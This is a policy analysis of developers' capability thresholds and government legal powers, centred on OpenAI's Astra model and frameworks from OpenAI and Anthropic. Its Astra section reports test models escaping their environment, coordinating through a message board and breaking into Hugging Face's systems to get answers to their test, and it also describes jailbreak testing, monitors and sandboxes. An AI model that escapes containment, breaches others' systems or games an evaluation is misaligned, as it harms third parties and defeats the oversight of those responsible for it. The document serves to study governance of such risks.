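# What governments can legally do when an AI model reaches its developer's most severe capability threshold

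## What is a developer's most severe capability threshold?

Frontier models are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Since 2023, the companies that build them have published safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do when a model has them. Anthropic published the first version of its framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, later counted twelve developers with such a framework, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

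A framework centres on capability thresholds, which describe abilities that, in the developer's judgement, could lead to severe harm without added protections. Some developers rank their thresholds in tiers and set themselves heavier obligations at higher tiers. In September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, placed its model Astra in its top tier, Critical. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed there. A government's legal options for such a model depend partly on what the label means and who applies it.

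### OpenAI's two tiers

OpenAI applied version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) to Astra. The framework concerns "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if the risk passes five tests. There must be a plausible causal path to severe harm, evaluators must be able to measure the capability, and the harm must meet that definition of severe. The harm must also not have been achievable with the tools of about 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. The three areas that pass are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI puts nuclear and radiological weapons on a secondary list, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

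Each tracked area has two thresholds. A model at High significantly increases a risk that already exists. A model at Critical brings a real risk of opening a new kind of route to severe harm, one with "no ready precedent". The definitions for each area are more concrete:

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | The model gives people with only a basic technical background meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools of 2021. | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a novel agent in the US disease-control agency's Class A. Or, connected to equipment, it completes the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention. |
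| Cybersecurity | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, either by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. | With tools but no human help, the model finds flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems that are in real use, and builds working zero-day exploits for them. Or, given only a high-level goal, it plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish. |
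| AI self-improvement | The model has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very able mid-career research engineer as an assistant, measured against 2024. | The model can fully automate AI research. The sign is either a superhuman research-scientist agent, or a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. |

A zero-day exploit attacks a software flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, and a hardened system is one whose owners have deliberately strengthened its defences. In every area, a model counts as Critical if it meets any one of the alternatives. The only number in the Critical definitions is the one-fifth figure for self-improvement. They don't specify how many systems count as "many" or how well protected a "hardened" system must be, so both are matters of judgement.

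### Capabilities and safeguards

A capability is what a model can do when someone tries hard to get it to, and a safeguard is anything that limits how that ability can be used in practice. OpenAI tries to measure capabilities with safeguards largely removed. To approximate what a capable attacker could extract, its testers use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses a request on safety grounds, at the highest settings and with the best supporting software available. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, since people keep finding better ways to draw abilities out of a finished model.

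Safeguards against malicious users include training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring what customers ask of it, and reserving the riskiest functions for vetted customers. Safeguards against a misaligned model, one that acts in ways its developer did not intend, include restricting its internet access, logging its actions, and requiring a human to approve the serious ones. Security controls protect the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

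OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports measures of both capability and safeguards. For capability, Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. For safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests for forbidden hacking help in separate tests that used jailbreaks (prompts that try to get round a model's refusals). Only capability decides the tier, so better safeguards do not bring a model down from Critical, but the company may still release a Critical model if it judges the safeguards good enough. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with the added protections listed in *Safety overview* (2026). A government that acted on the tier alone would be responding to what the model could do without its protections, which may be much more harmful than what the public can get it to do.

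### Why Critical applies before release

At its High threshold, OpenAI requires security controls while it develops a model and safeguards against misuse before release. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. It does so because the risks it describes begin with internal use, which means running a model inside the company that built it. A model that can break into almost any software could break into OpenAI's own infrastructure, and a model that automates AI research could speed up progress until the company's oversight no longer kept pace.

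In all three areas, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The halt is a written commitment, but OpenAI also sets the standard for ending it. In April 2025 no such standard existed. The sample safeguards in the framework's appendix are for the High threshold, and OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. In August 2026, when Astra may have reached Critical, OpenAI was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

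By November, OpenAI was grouping its protections by stage. *Managing frontier AI risk* lists sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal deployment, and protection against misuse and misalignment at scale for external deployment.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind set their most demanding thresholds for automated AI research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 of July, has four thresholds, none of them for cyberattack. Its strictest measures apply if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly the cause. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), still the newest in late September according to Rijo's *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous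 AI* (2026), has a cyber threshold, but requires safeguards against misuse at that threshold only for external release. It recommends its highest security level for a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI. A model with Astra's hacking ability would therefore have faced different requirements at each of the three companies.

### Who decides that a model has crossed the line

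The developer itself decides whether a model has reached the threshold. At OpenAI, staff run the tests and compile a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel appointed by the company's leadership. The panel weighs the test scores and other evidence, reaches what OpenAI calls a holistic judgement, and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or a delegate, makes the final decision and can do so without the panel. A board committee oversees the process, and the board may reverse the decision. OpenAI brings in outside testers when it thinks a case warrants it and when testing is "available and feasible".

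Other developers have similar arrangements. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, though in some cases the company must also give its risk report to an outside reviewer, who publishes comments on it. Google DeepMind refers only to "the appropriate governance function". One analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the latest changes but criticised the framework for still relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

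The practical case for this arrangement is that the developer has the model, the computing power and the people who know how to test it, and until recently hardly anyone else did. But a company can also change its own rules, so a threshold of this kind binds the developer only for as long as the developer keeps it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, recounts that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next capability level. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that approach. It now separates its own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which it will not promise to follow alone, and it promises to delay development only in certain situations, for example when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops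 while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and it may well be right.

For the same reason, crossing a threshold has no legal effect of its own. Entering OpenAI's Critical tier does not by itself break any law or give any official power over the model. A legislature can change this by requiring developers to report such findings or follow their own frameworks, or by writing a threshold into law. Some have begun to do so, and GovAI describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for legislation in California, New York and the European Union. But the legal categories need not match the company tiers. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document on how its practices meet the Californian and European rules, OpenAI (2026) notes that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on the legal thresholds for computing power.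 A model could therefore reach OpenAI's Critical tier without falling into any special legal category, or the reverse.

### What a government might want to do

Suppose a developer has concluded that a model belongs in its top tier. A government might want to do any of the following.

1. Learn of the finding. The evidence starts out inside the company, so officials need either a duty to report or a developer who chooses to tell them.
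2. Test the model. An ordinary customer account would not be enough, because refusals hide what the model can do. Government testers would need something like the low-refusal version that the developer's own testers use.
3. Delay the release. There may be little time for this. OpenAI released Astra two days after it announced the Critical designation.
4. Withdraw a model that is already out. If customers have only API access, using the model over the internet while the weights stay on the developer's servers, the developer can switch it off. If it has published the weights, no order will bring the copies back.
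5. Stop training or internal use. Another unreleased OpenAI model had already breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Axios reported. An order to stop would have to specify what must stop, because a developer runs many jobs at once. In August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company kept its largest planned training run on hold while smaller-scale training went on.
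6. Secure the weights. Whoever holds them and has enough computing power can run the model, and Google DeepMind warns that their release may let people remove the safeguards too. A government could require a particular standard of protection or limit who may have access.
7. Take control of the model, either by taking custody of the weights or by deciding who may use it and for what. Custody would be of little use without the hardware and the staff to run the model.

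At OpenAI, the danger that separates Critical from High is present before the model is released. An authority that could only block releases would not address that danger.

### Statutory authority and emergency powers

Governments can ask developers to cooperate voluntarily, and developers sometimes agree. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI committed to working with government agencies on testing Astra. The law matters when a company refuses, or when officials do not want to depend on its goodwill.

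To compel a private company, an official generally needs statutory authority, which is power granted by a legislature. A US agency has only the powers that Congress has granted it, and a company can ask a court to strike down an order that exceeds them. The president also has some power directly from the Constitution, but it is limited. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War without a statute that allowed it, the Supreme Court ruled against him.

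A government also needs legal authority for the specific action it takes. A law that lets an agency demand test results does not let it halt a training run, and an export law may not cover a model that only American employees use on American servers. Each of the seven steps therefore needs its own legal basis, and a government may have one for only some of them.

Emergency powers are mostly powers that a legislature has written into statute in advance, for use when a stated condition arises, usually a formal declaration of emergency. They let the executive act faster and with fewer procedural steps than ordinary law requires. In the United States, a declaration makes available only the powers that Congress has attached to it, and those powers keep their own limits. For example, under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a president who has declared a national emergency may restrict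 only dealings that involve foreign interests, however grave the emergency is.

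## What do the developers' frameworks say about government?

Even without a law requiring it, a developer could promise in its safety framework to tell an agency when a model reaches the top tier, and to wait for the agency's answer before going on. OpenAI and Anthropic mention governments several times in their frameworks, mostly as advisers or makers of future rules. But neither company commits to telling an official that a model has reached that tier, or gives officials any part in the decision that follows.

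Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy as current when it updated its policy page on 2 December. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had concluded the document, most of it from 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI appears not to have published the replacement by early December, which would leave version 2 in force.

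OpenAI also wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy Californian and European law. The Frontier Governance Framework sorts cyber capabilities into three tiers and describes Tier 3 in almost the same words that the Preparedness Framework uses to define Critical. A model with Astra's hacking ability would therefore be in the top tier of both documents.

### The clauses side by side

| Question | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 |
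|---|---|---|---|
| Must the company tell a government that a model has reached the top tier? | No. OpenAI will publish test results for "major deployments". | No. OpenAI will report safety incidents where a law requires it. | No. Anthropic will publish an analysis within 30 days of finding certain new risks in a model it uses internally. |
| May officials test the model or see unpublished evidence? | They have no right to. OpenAI brings in outside testers when it sees a need. | They have no right to. OpenAI "may solicit" outside input. | They have no right to. In some cases an outside reviewer must see an almost complete risk report. |
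| Does an official have a say in stopping or resuming work? | No. | No. | No. |
| Who decides? | The chief executive or a delegate. The board may reverse the decision. | The same people. The directors of OpenAI Ireland oversee risk for EU purposes. | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. In one case the board and a trust must also approve. |
| What if a rival has already crossed the line? | OpenAI may lower its safeguards, on conditions. | No clause. | Some promises to delay depend on what rivals have and how well they protect it. |
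| Can the company change the rule afterwards? | Yes, by its ordinary decision process. | Yes. It publishes material changes within 30 days. | Yes, with the board's approval. It publishes the change by the day it takes effect. |

### Telling a government

Under the Preparedness Framework, officials would learn of a Critical model as the public would, by reading what OpenAI publishes. For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the results in each tracked area and its reasons for deploying. For a model beyond High, it also promises information about safeguards. It may redact or summarise any of this to protect safety or intellectual property.

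OpenAI's framework does not define a "major" deployment. Elsewhere it counts some agents used only by OpenAI's own staff as deployments, so a Critical model in heavy internal use might qualify. A model still in training probably would not, although the dangers that separate Critical from High begin during development. The framework also sets no deadline for announcing a finding, though OpenAI did announce its finding on Astra before it released the model.

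OpenAI's framework treats the US government as a source of advice. When OpenAI assesses which capabilities could lead to severe harm, it takes feedback from "the U.S. government and its partners" when it considers this appropriate. The framework comes closest to giving officials a role on nuclear and radiological weapons, where OpenAI may respond to a dangerous capability by heightening safeguards in consultation with "appropriate US government actors". However, those weapons are on OpenAI's secondary list and have no High or Critical threshold. For a model that reaches Critical in cybersecurity, as Astra did, the framework's only instruction is to halt further development, and OpenAI can choose whether to consult anyone outside the company.

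In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI commits to checking each safety incident against the applicable laws and, if it is reportable, sending the information to the appropriate authorities within the legal deadline. Reaching a capability threshold is not itself an incident, because it is a finding about what a model could do rather than an event, such as a model getting out of its test environment. A developer may have a Critical model for months without a reportable incident, and this clause would not require it to tell the authorities during that time.

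OpenAI applies the legal document to risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, far below the Preparedness Framework's bar for severe harm. But the document covers fewer uses of models than the Preparedness Framework does. It applies to models that OpenAI has released, and to internal use only "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model getting round oversight. OpenAI also lists a notification from a regulator or the press among the ways it might learn of an incident of its own.

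Anthropic has the firmest timetable. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which sets out the dangers of its models and whether it thinks the benefits justify them. Between reports, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use, even an unreleased one, could pose risks well beyond those it has already analysed. This requirement covers only the risks that a misaligned model sabotages important work and that models automate research. A large increase in an internal model's ability to help make biological weapons would not trigger it, and Anthropic has no cyber threshold at all. An agency that relied on the requirement could also learn of a model's risks from Anthropic's website a month after the company identified them.

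Anthropic makes one promise to officials. If its models can substitute for the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, it will identify the most worrying routes to an attack, write policy recommendations for early detection and response, and share them with policymakers. That would help a health or security agency prepare, but the agency would not necessarily learn which model had crossed the threshold, or when.

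Outside its frameworks, OpenAI has been more receptive to working with governments. In August it committed to work with them on Astra, and in its post on the pause in training it wrote that it intends "to involve external organizations" as its approach develops. Both are statements of intent that name no agency or deadline, and it's hard to see what OpenAI would have to do, or fail to do, to break them.

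### Testing the model and seeing the evidence

A government that knew of the finding would next want to check it. OpenAI leaves outside testing to its own judgement in both documents. Anthropic goes further in one situation. It must give a Risk Report to at least one external reviewer if the report covers a model that has crossed its threshold for automated research and the public version omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the overall risk. It may withhold from the reviewer only what the law forbids it to share or what it must keep back to protect its legal rights.

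Anthropic sends the reviewer the report within a week of sending it to the board, and asks for public comments within 30 days. Reviewers must know how tests of dangerous capabilities can mislead, have reasons to be candid, and have no financial interest in the company. They can publish their disagreements, including criticism of how Anthropic behaved during the review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has an oversight role at the company, must approve the choice of reviewer and can request a review in other cases.

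These criteria allow a government testing institute to be the reviewer but don't require it. The reviewer receives a report about the model and can ask follow-up questions, but Anthropic doesn't promise access to the model itself. A reviewer could therefore find a gap in the reasoning but be unable to run the test that would resolve it.

Since the autumn, both companies have given outsiders more access than their frameworks require. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes a voluntary commitment to "embedded evaluators", who work inside the company with access like an employee's, and reports that the work has begun. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Its protocols provide for a secure on-site environment, discussions with employees, a way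 to resolve disputes, and delays before publication. These arrangements largely answer the objection that a frontier model is too sensitive to show to outsiders. But none of the four assessors is a public body, and a government has no claim on what they find.

### Who can stop the work, or restart it

Executives make the final decision at both companies, but the frameworks handle hard decisions differently. OpenAI's chief executive, or a delegate, may accept "any residual risks" that remain after safeguards. If a risk develops suddenly, the chair of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group coordinates an immediate response with the company's leadership through a fast-track procedure. The procedure does not include an emergency call to a government agency.

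A developer may concede that AI is imposing a high level of risk on the world but argue that it can go ahead because its own model adds little to what rivals are doing anyway. If this argument plays a major role in a decision, Anthropic additionally requires explicit approval from the board and the trust. Where the industry-wide risk is high, it must also describe the steps it took to encourage "appropriate regulatory action", including its dealings with policymakers. It is unusual for a company's own rules to require it to account for its lobbying, but Anthropic still does not have to ask a regulator's permission to go ahead.

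In its recommendations for the whole industry, Anthropic says it would be best for third parties to govern all the relevant developers, deciding which of them must argue that their systems are safe and which arguments are adequate. National regulation is one form this could take, and Anthropic would like countries to harmonise their standards. This comes close to describing a licensing authority, but it is a recommendation, and Anthropic does not commit in advance to submitting to such a body.

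*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes tiers that determine who may use which AI systems, and compares three ways to assign them. Developers can assign their own tiers, which is quick but lacks independent verification. Regulators can set thresholds in law, which carries authority but is slow and coarse. Toh and Jain prefer that an independent evaluation body, such as a national AI safety institute, certify the tier against published tests. The present system is faster, since a developer can slow its own training on a suspicion, long before an outside body has finished its tests, but this supports letting the developer act first much more than it supports letting it act alone.

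### When a rival gets there first

Both companies have clauses about competitors, but the clauses work in nearly opposite ways. OpenAI starts with strict requirements but may relax them in a given area if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical model in that area without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" what has happened, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival, with information to back that up.

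These are serious conditions, but the first is difficult for a company to meet because developers guard the details of their safeguards and may not announce what an unreleased model can do. A government agency that had tested both models could confirm the facts more easily, but OpenAI gives no agency that job and is required only to tell the public. OpenAI could respond to another company's actions by loosening safeguards that officials had been counting on, without consulting them.

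Anthropic makes no general promise to delay, but it commits to act in certain circumstances. If it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and release until it has that argument or loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, it will match or exceed their protections, delaying if necessary. If a single competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily by delaying.

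None of the promises to delay covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is arguably the situation governments should worry about most. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider pausing" in cases its commitments do not cover, and it might pause, but it has not committed to doing so. The gap follows from Anthropic's view that a careful developer who stops alone just gives the lead to the others. If that is right, only someone with power over all the competitors can close the gap.

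### Changing the rule after the event

OpenAI calls its framework "a living document". The Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes, the leadership decides on them, and the whole text comes up for review at least once a year. The framework sets no waiting period and does not bar amendments after a model has reached the threshold in question. OpenAI promises to publish material changes to the Frontier Governance Framework, with its reasons, within 30 days, so a revised rule could be in force for a month before an official outside the company read it.

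Anthropic's board must approve any change to its framework, after consulting the trust, and the company must publish the new text on or before the day it takes effect. Anthropic used this procedure for versions 3.0 to 3.4, which all appeared between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Version 3.0 dropped the original commitment to pause.

Smaller edits can matter as much to anyone waiting for a threshold to be crossed. In July, Anthropic revised its test for automated research to specify that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools speed up research dramatically but other factors slow it down enough to keep overall progress level. It explained that the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement and "has proven difficult to operationalize". That explanation is believable, but a government that had planned to act when Anthropic announced a crossing would have found that the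 conditions for that announcement had changed.

There is a good case for letting companies amend their frameworks quickly. The unreleased OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was running without monitoring because the company had underestimated what it could do, according to Constantin's summary of an account by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI then made monitoring mandatory for training runs of its most capable models. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the runs themselves. It would be bad if a procedure delayed a correction like that for six months. However, a company can also use the same process to weaken a rule. A framework could let stricter rules take effect immediately and require a notice period for looser ones, but neither company's does. Anthropic commissions a yearly outside review of whether it followed its main procedures, but the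 reviewer does not judge whether the rules are good.

### Why the companies leave government out

The most basic explanation is legal, since a private company cannot confer public power. If Anthropic wrote that CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, could halt the company's training runs, CAISI would gain no statutory authority, and Anthropic could delete the sentence at the next revision. This is a sound reason not to pretend to give officials a veto, but it does not explain why there is no promise to inform them, because anyone may notify an agency.

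Self-interest might explain more. An official who hears that a model is in the top tier may ask for a delay or look for a power to impose one, and a company with a launch date has reason to avoid prompting either. Neither company gives this as its motive, and their public statements suggest otherwise. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), conceded that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules", asked Congress for mandatory requirements based on capability, and called for shared standards for when development should slow or stop. In November, Amodei outlined a law that would include risk assessments, audits and limits on the pace of development.

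It is easier for a developer to ask for a law that binds everyone than to accept the same burden alone, and Anthropic is honest that competition is the reason. Competition is a good reason not to pause alone, since rivals would catch up, but a much weaker reason not to tell the government about a finding. Telling an agency takes little staff time and gives competitors nothing unless the agency acts on the information. If fear of what the agency might do is the real obstacle, the argument about competition has become an argument from self-interest.

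Even the reporting rules OpenAI has asked for mostly cover incidents. Lehane wants developers to give affected parties prompt written notice when a model breaks through another organisation's security during development and accesses its protected systems or data. Lehane also supports reporting other serious incidents to the federal government, but said OpenAI was still working out which incidents should count.

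The companies may also have had no obvious office to notify. CAISI tests models, but that is a different job from receiving a formal warning and deciding how the government should respond. The White House was not demanding a larger role either. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026, covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The vice president said that day that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. The accord came after both frameworks,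 so it cannot explain their wording, but it suggests that the White House would have given companies no reason to add a notice clause.

### What a framework could promise

None of these explanations prevents a developer from making promises about its own conduct. It could promise to tell a named office within, say, two days of placing a model in the top tier. It could offer government testers the unredacted report and the low-refusal version of the model that its own staff use. It could also agree to follow a specified procedure, such as holding a release for a fixed number of days while officials respond, without implying that officials have the power to order the delay.

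Clauses giving government a role would not be hard to draft. The companies have already written most of them for other parties, so the main change would be to name the government as the recipient. Anthropic accepts a 30-day deadline for publishing its analysis of a dangerous internal model, shows outside reviewers almost everything, and in one case waits for its board and trust to approve. OpenAI has a process for getting incident reports to the right authorities on time and has worked out how assessors can operate on its premises.

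Even a promise that the company could withdraw would be useful. An agency that expected a notice could have testers cleared and equipment ready, and the company would have to drop the clause in public, probably with reporters asking why. Choosing which government to notify might be delicate. OpenAI already has an American company responsible for compliance in California and an Irish one responsible for compliance in the European Union. If it promised the US government early access to a model that can break into hardened systems, the EU would have good grounds to ask for the same, and the US government might well object.

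## What happened when OpenAI's Astra reached the top tier?

OpenAI designated Astra Critical six weeks after disclosing that some of its other models had broken into another company's systems. During those six weeks, it slowed its training, tightened its security and tested Astra. OpenAI made these decisions itself, under its own framework. US officials knew of the delay by early August and reviewed Astra before its release, but no agency appears to have publicly approved the release, delayed it or attached conditions.

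### The Hugging Face incident

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models under test had escaped their test environment and entered Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI had been measuring how well the models could attack software, so it had made them less likely to refuse and left off the filters that protect the public versions. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI had never planned to release. They found a way onto the internet through a previously unknown software flaw, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test, and broke in to get them.

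Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion, and announced it the week before OpenAI did. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype. It also brought in the security company CrowdStrike, and asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to assess how the models had behaved. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee oversaw the review.

Later reports showed that the incident was larger than it first seemed. Representative Greg Casar (2026) summarized them in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 2 September. About 1,200 agents had coordinated through an improvised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Agents had first crossed OpenAI's internet boundary on 26 May. OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and again on 5 July, but the evaluations continued both times. Casar also objected that the outside investigators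 had only six days of supervised access and could not look at anything after 13 July.

A White House official said in July that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, had been briefed on the disclosure and was monitoring the situation. It is less clear what OpenAI gave the authorities. Casar had asked whether the company had shared information about the incident with law enforcement or any government agency, and its 31 August reply did not name any.

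### Had a model already crossed the line?

Outside experts told Fortune that the incident already met OpenAI's definition of Critical. Under that definition, a model can qualify by carrying out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. Here the goal was to solve a test. By OpenAI's account, the models identified Hugging Face as a worthwhile target on their own and linked weaknesses across two companies' systems without seeing the source code. OpenAI called the result "an unprecedented cyber incident".

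One could reply that Hugging Face's systems may not have been "hardened" in the framework's sense, and that the models got part of the way with stolen credentials, a very old method. Hundreds of agents running on more than one model also took part, so it is hard to say what any single model could have done. The number of agents is a weak objection, though, because OpenAI later let Astra use up to 64 subagents in the tests on which it based Astra's Critical designation.

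OpenAI has not settled whether the prototype was Critical. On 7 August it wrote that it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol at High. Casar asked what level OpenAI had assigned to the prototype, who had assigned it and when, and whether the required safeguards were in place before the evaluation began. He had no answer by 2 September. The date of classification matters because, if the prototype was Critical, OpenAI should have had safeguards in place before the evaluation, and a company that classifies a model late will also be late in applying them.

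### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face attack. In early August, after a few days of internal tests and some expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in the model. OpenAI announced this the next day, 7 August. It paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training.

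OpenAI gave its framework as the reason for the delay, and no official appears to have ordered it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plans to delay the release. That wording suggests that OpenAI had already made the decision when it told officials.

The halt was partial, because work on Astra could continue wherever it met the new controls. This seems a fair reading of the framework, but OpenAI wrote the controls, judged them adequate, and decided which jobs met them. On 18 August, OpenAI reported that many Astra jobs were still on hold and that it was moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first. It also said that when its monitors raise a top-priority alert, the teams on call have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false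 alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

In the same post, OpenAI described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI later explained that the pause followed the Hugging Face incident, rather than Astra reaching the Critical threshold. The company held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted the biggest of them on 28 August, four days before it designated Astra.

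In a single post on 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release, so the public learned of the designation only once OpenAI had cleared the model. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company declined that day to give a release date. The release followed two days later. Officials who waited for the formal finding therefore had two days' warning, compared with almost four weeks for those who had paid attention on 7 August.

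### The evidence for the designation

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model, describes the tests. In the most persuasive ones, Astra made long attempts in a laboratory to break into widely used software. OpenAI's experts supervised for safety but could not offer Astra ideas or steer its research. Astra found several unknown flaws in a web browser and combined them into a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then realised that this version of the browser lacked some normal protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours.

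OpenAI was more cautious about Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench. The test uses old flaws that Astra may have seen in training, and in one case the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given but succeeded by recalling another. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed too recently for Astra to have learned about them. Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found two previously unknown flaws.

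Irregular, a private security laboratory, tested the model for OpenAI and reports its results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The table combines some of those results with OpenAI's own.

| Test | Task | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Complete long attack scenarios, at least once each | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
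| Sandbox Bench (OpenAI) | Break software of the kinds that OpenAI's internal systems use | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| SRE-Bench (OpenAI) | Work out how programs function without their source code, in four attempts | 99.2% | 68.7% |

Irregular's results also include some evidence against the designation. Astra solved none of the seven hardest FrontierCyber challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The framework's first definition of Critical calls for working attacks on "many" hardened critical systems, but the laboratory tests covered only one browser and one operating system. To its credit, OpenAI chose the stricter label, but these results and the vagueness of "many" would have let it defend a rating of High.

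### Safeguards and release terms

Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI first released Astra to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, its access programme for cyber defence. Paying ChatGPT customers and developers were to follow "in the coming days". OpenAI kept the most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers and planned to extend them to verified defenders through a tier called Daybreak Blue.

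In OpenAI's tests, the standard version of Astra completed 2.4 per cent of requests to build a demonstration attack on a known type of flaw, while the Daybreak Blue version completed 92 per cent. Much of the protection therefore depends on how OpenAI decides who counts as a defender. The company checks identities, requires individual members to use stronger account security, and is taking steps to restrict access in what it considers high-risk jurisdictions.

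For everyone else, OpenAI relies on several layers of safeguards. It trained Astra to refuse forbidden hacking requests, and the model refused 91.5 per cent of the time when tested against jailbreaks, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers look for signs of misuse and can block an answer, and accounts that seem risky get a more restrictive version of the model. Four private firms, given more information than an ordinary user has, tried to get past these safeguards and found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new jailbreaks, and the company then took measures against them.

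A separate monitor watches for actions the user did not authorise and can pause or end a task. It runs alongside the model instead of checking each step in advance, so some harm may occur before it intervenes. In some developer interfaces, it can raise an alert but cannot stop the task automatically.

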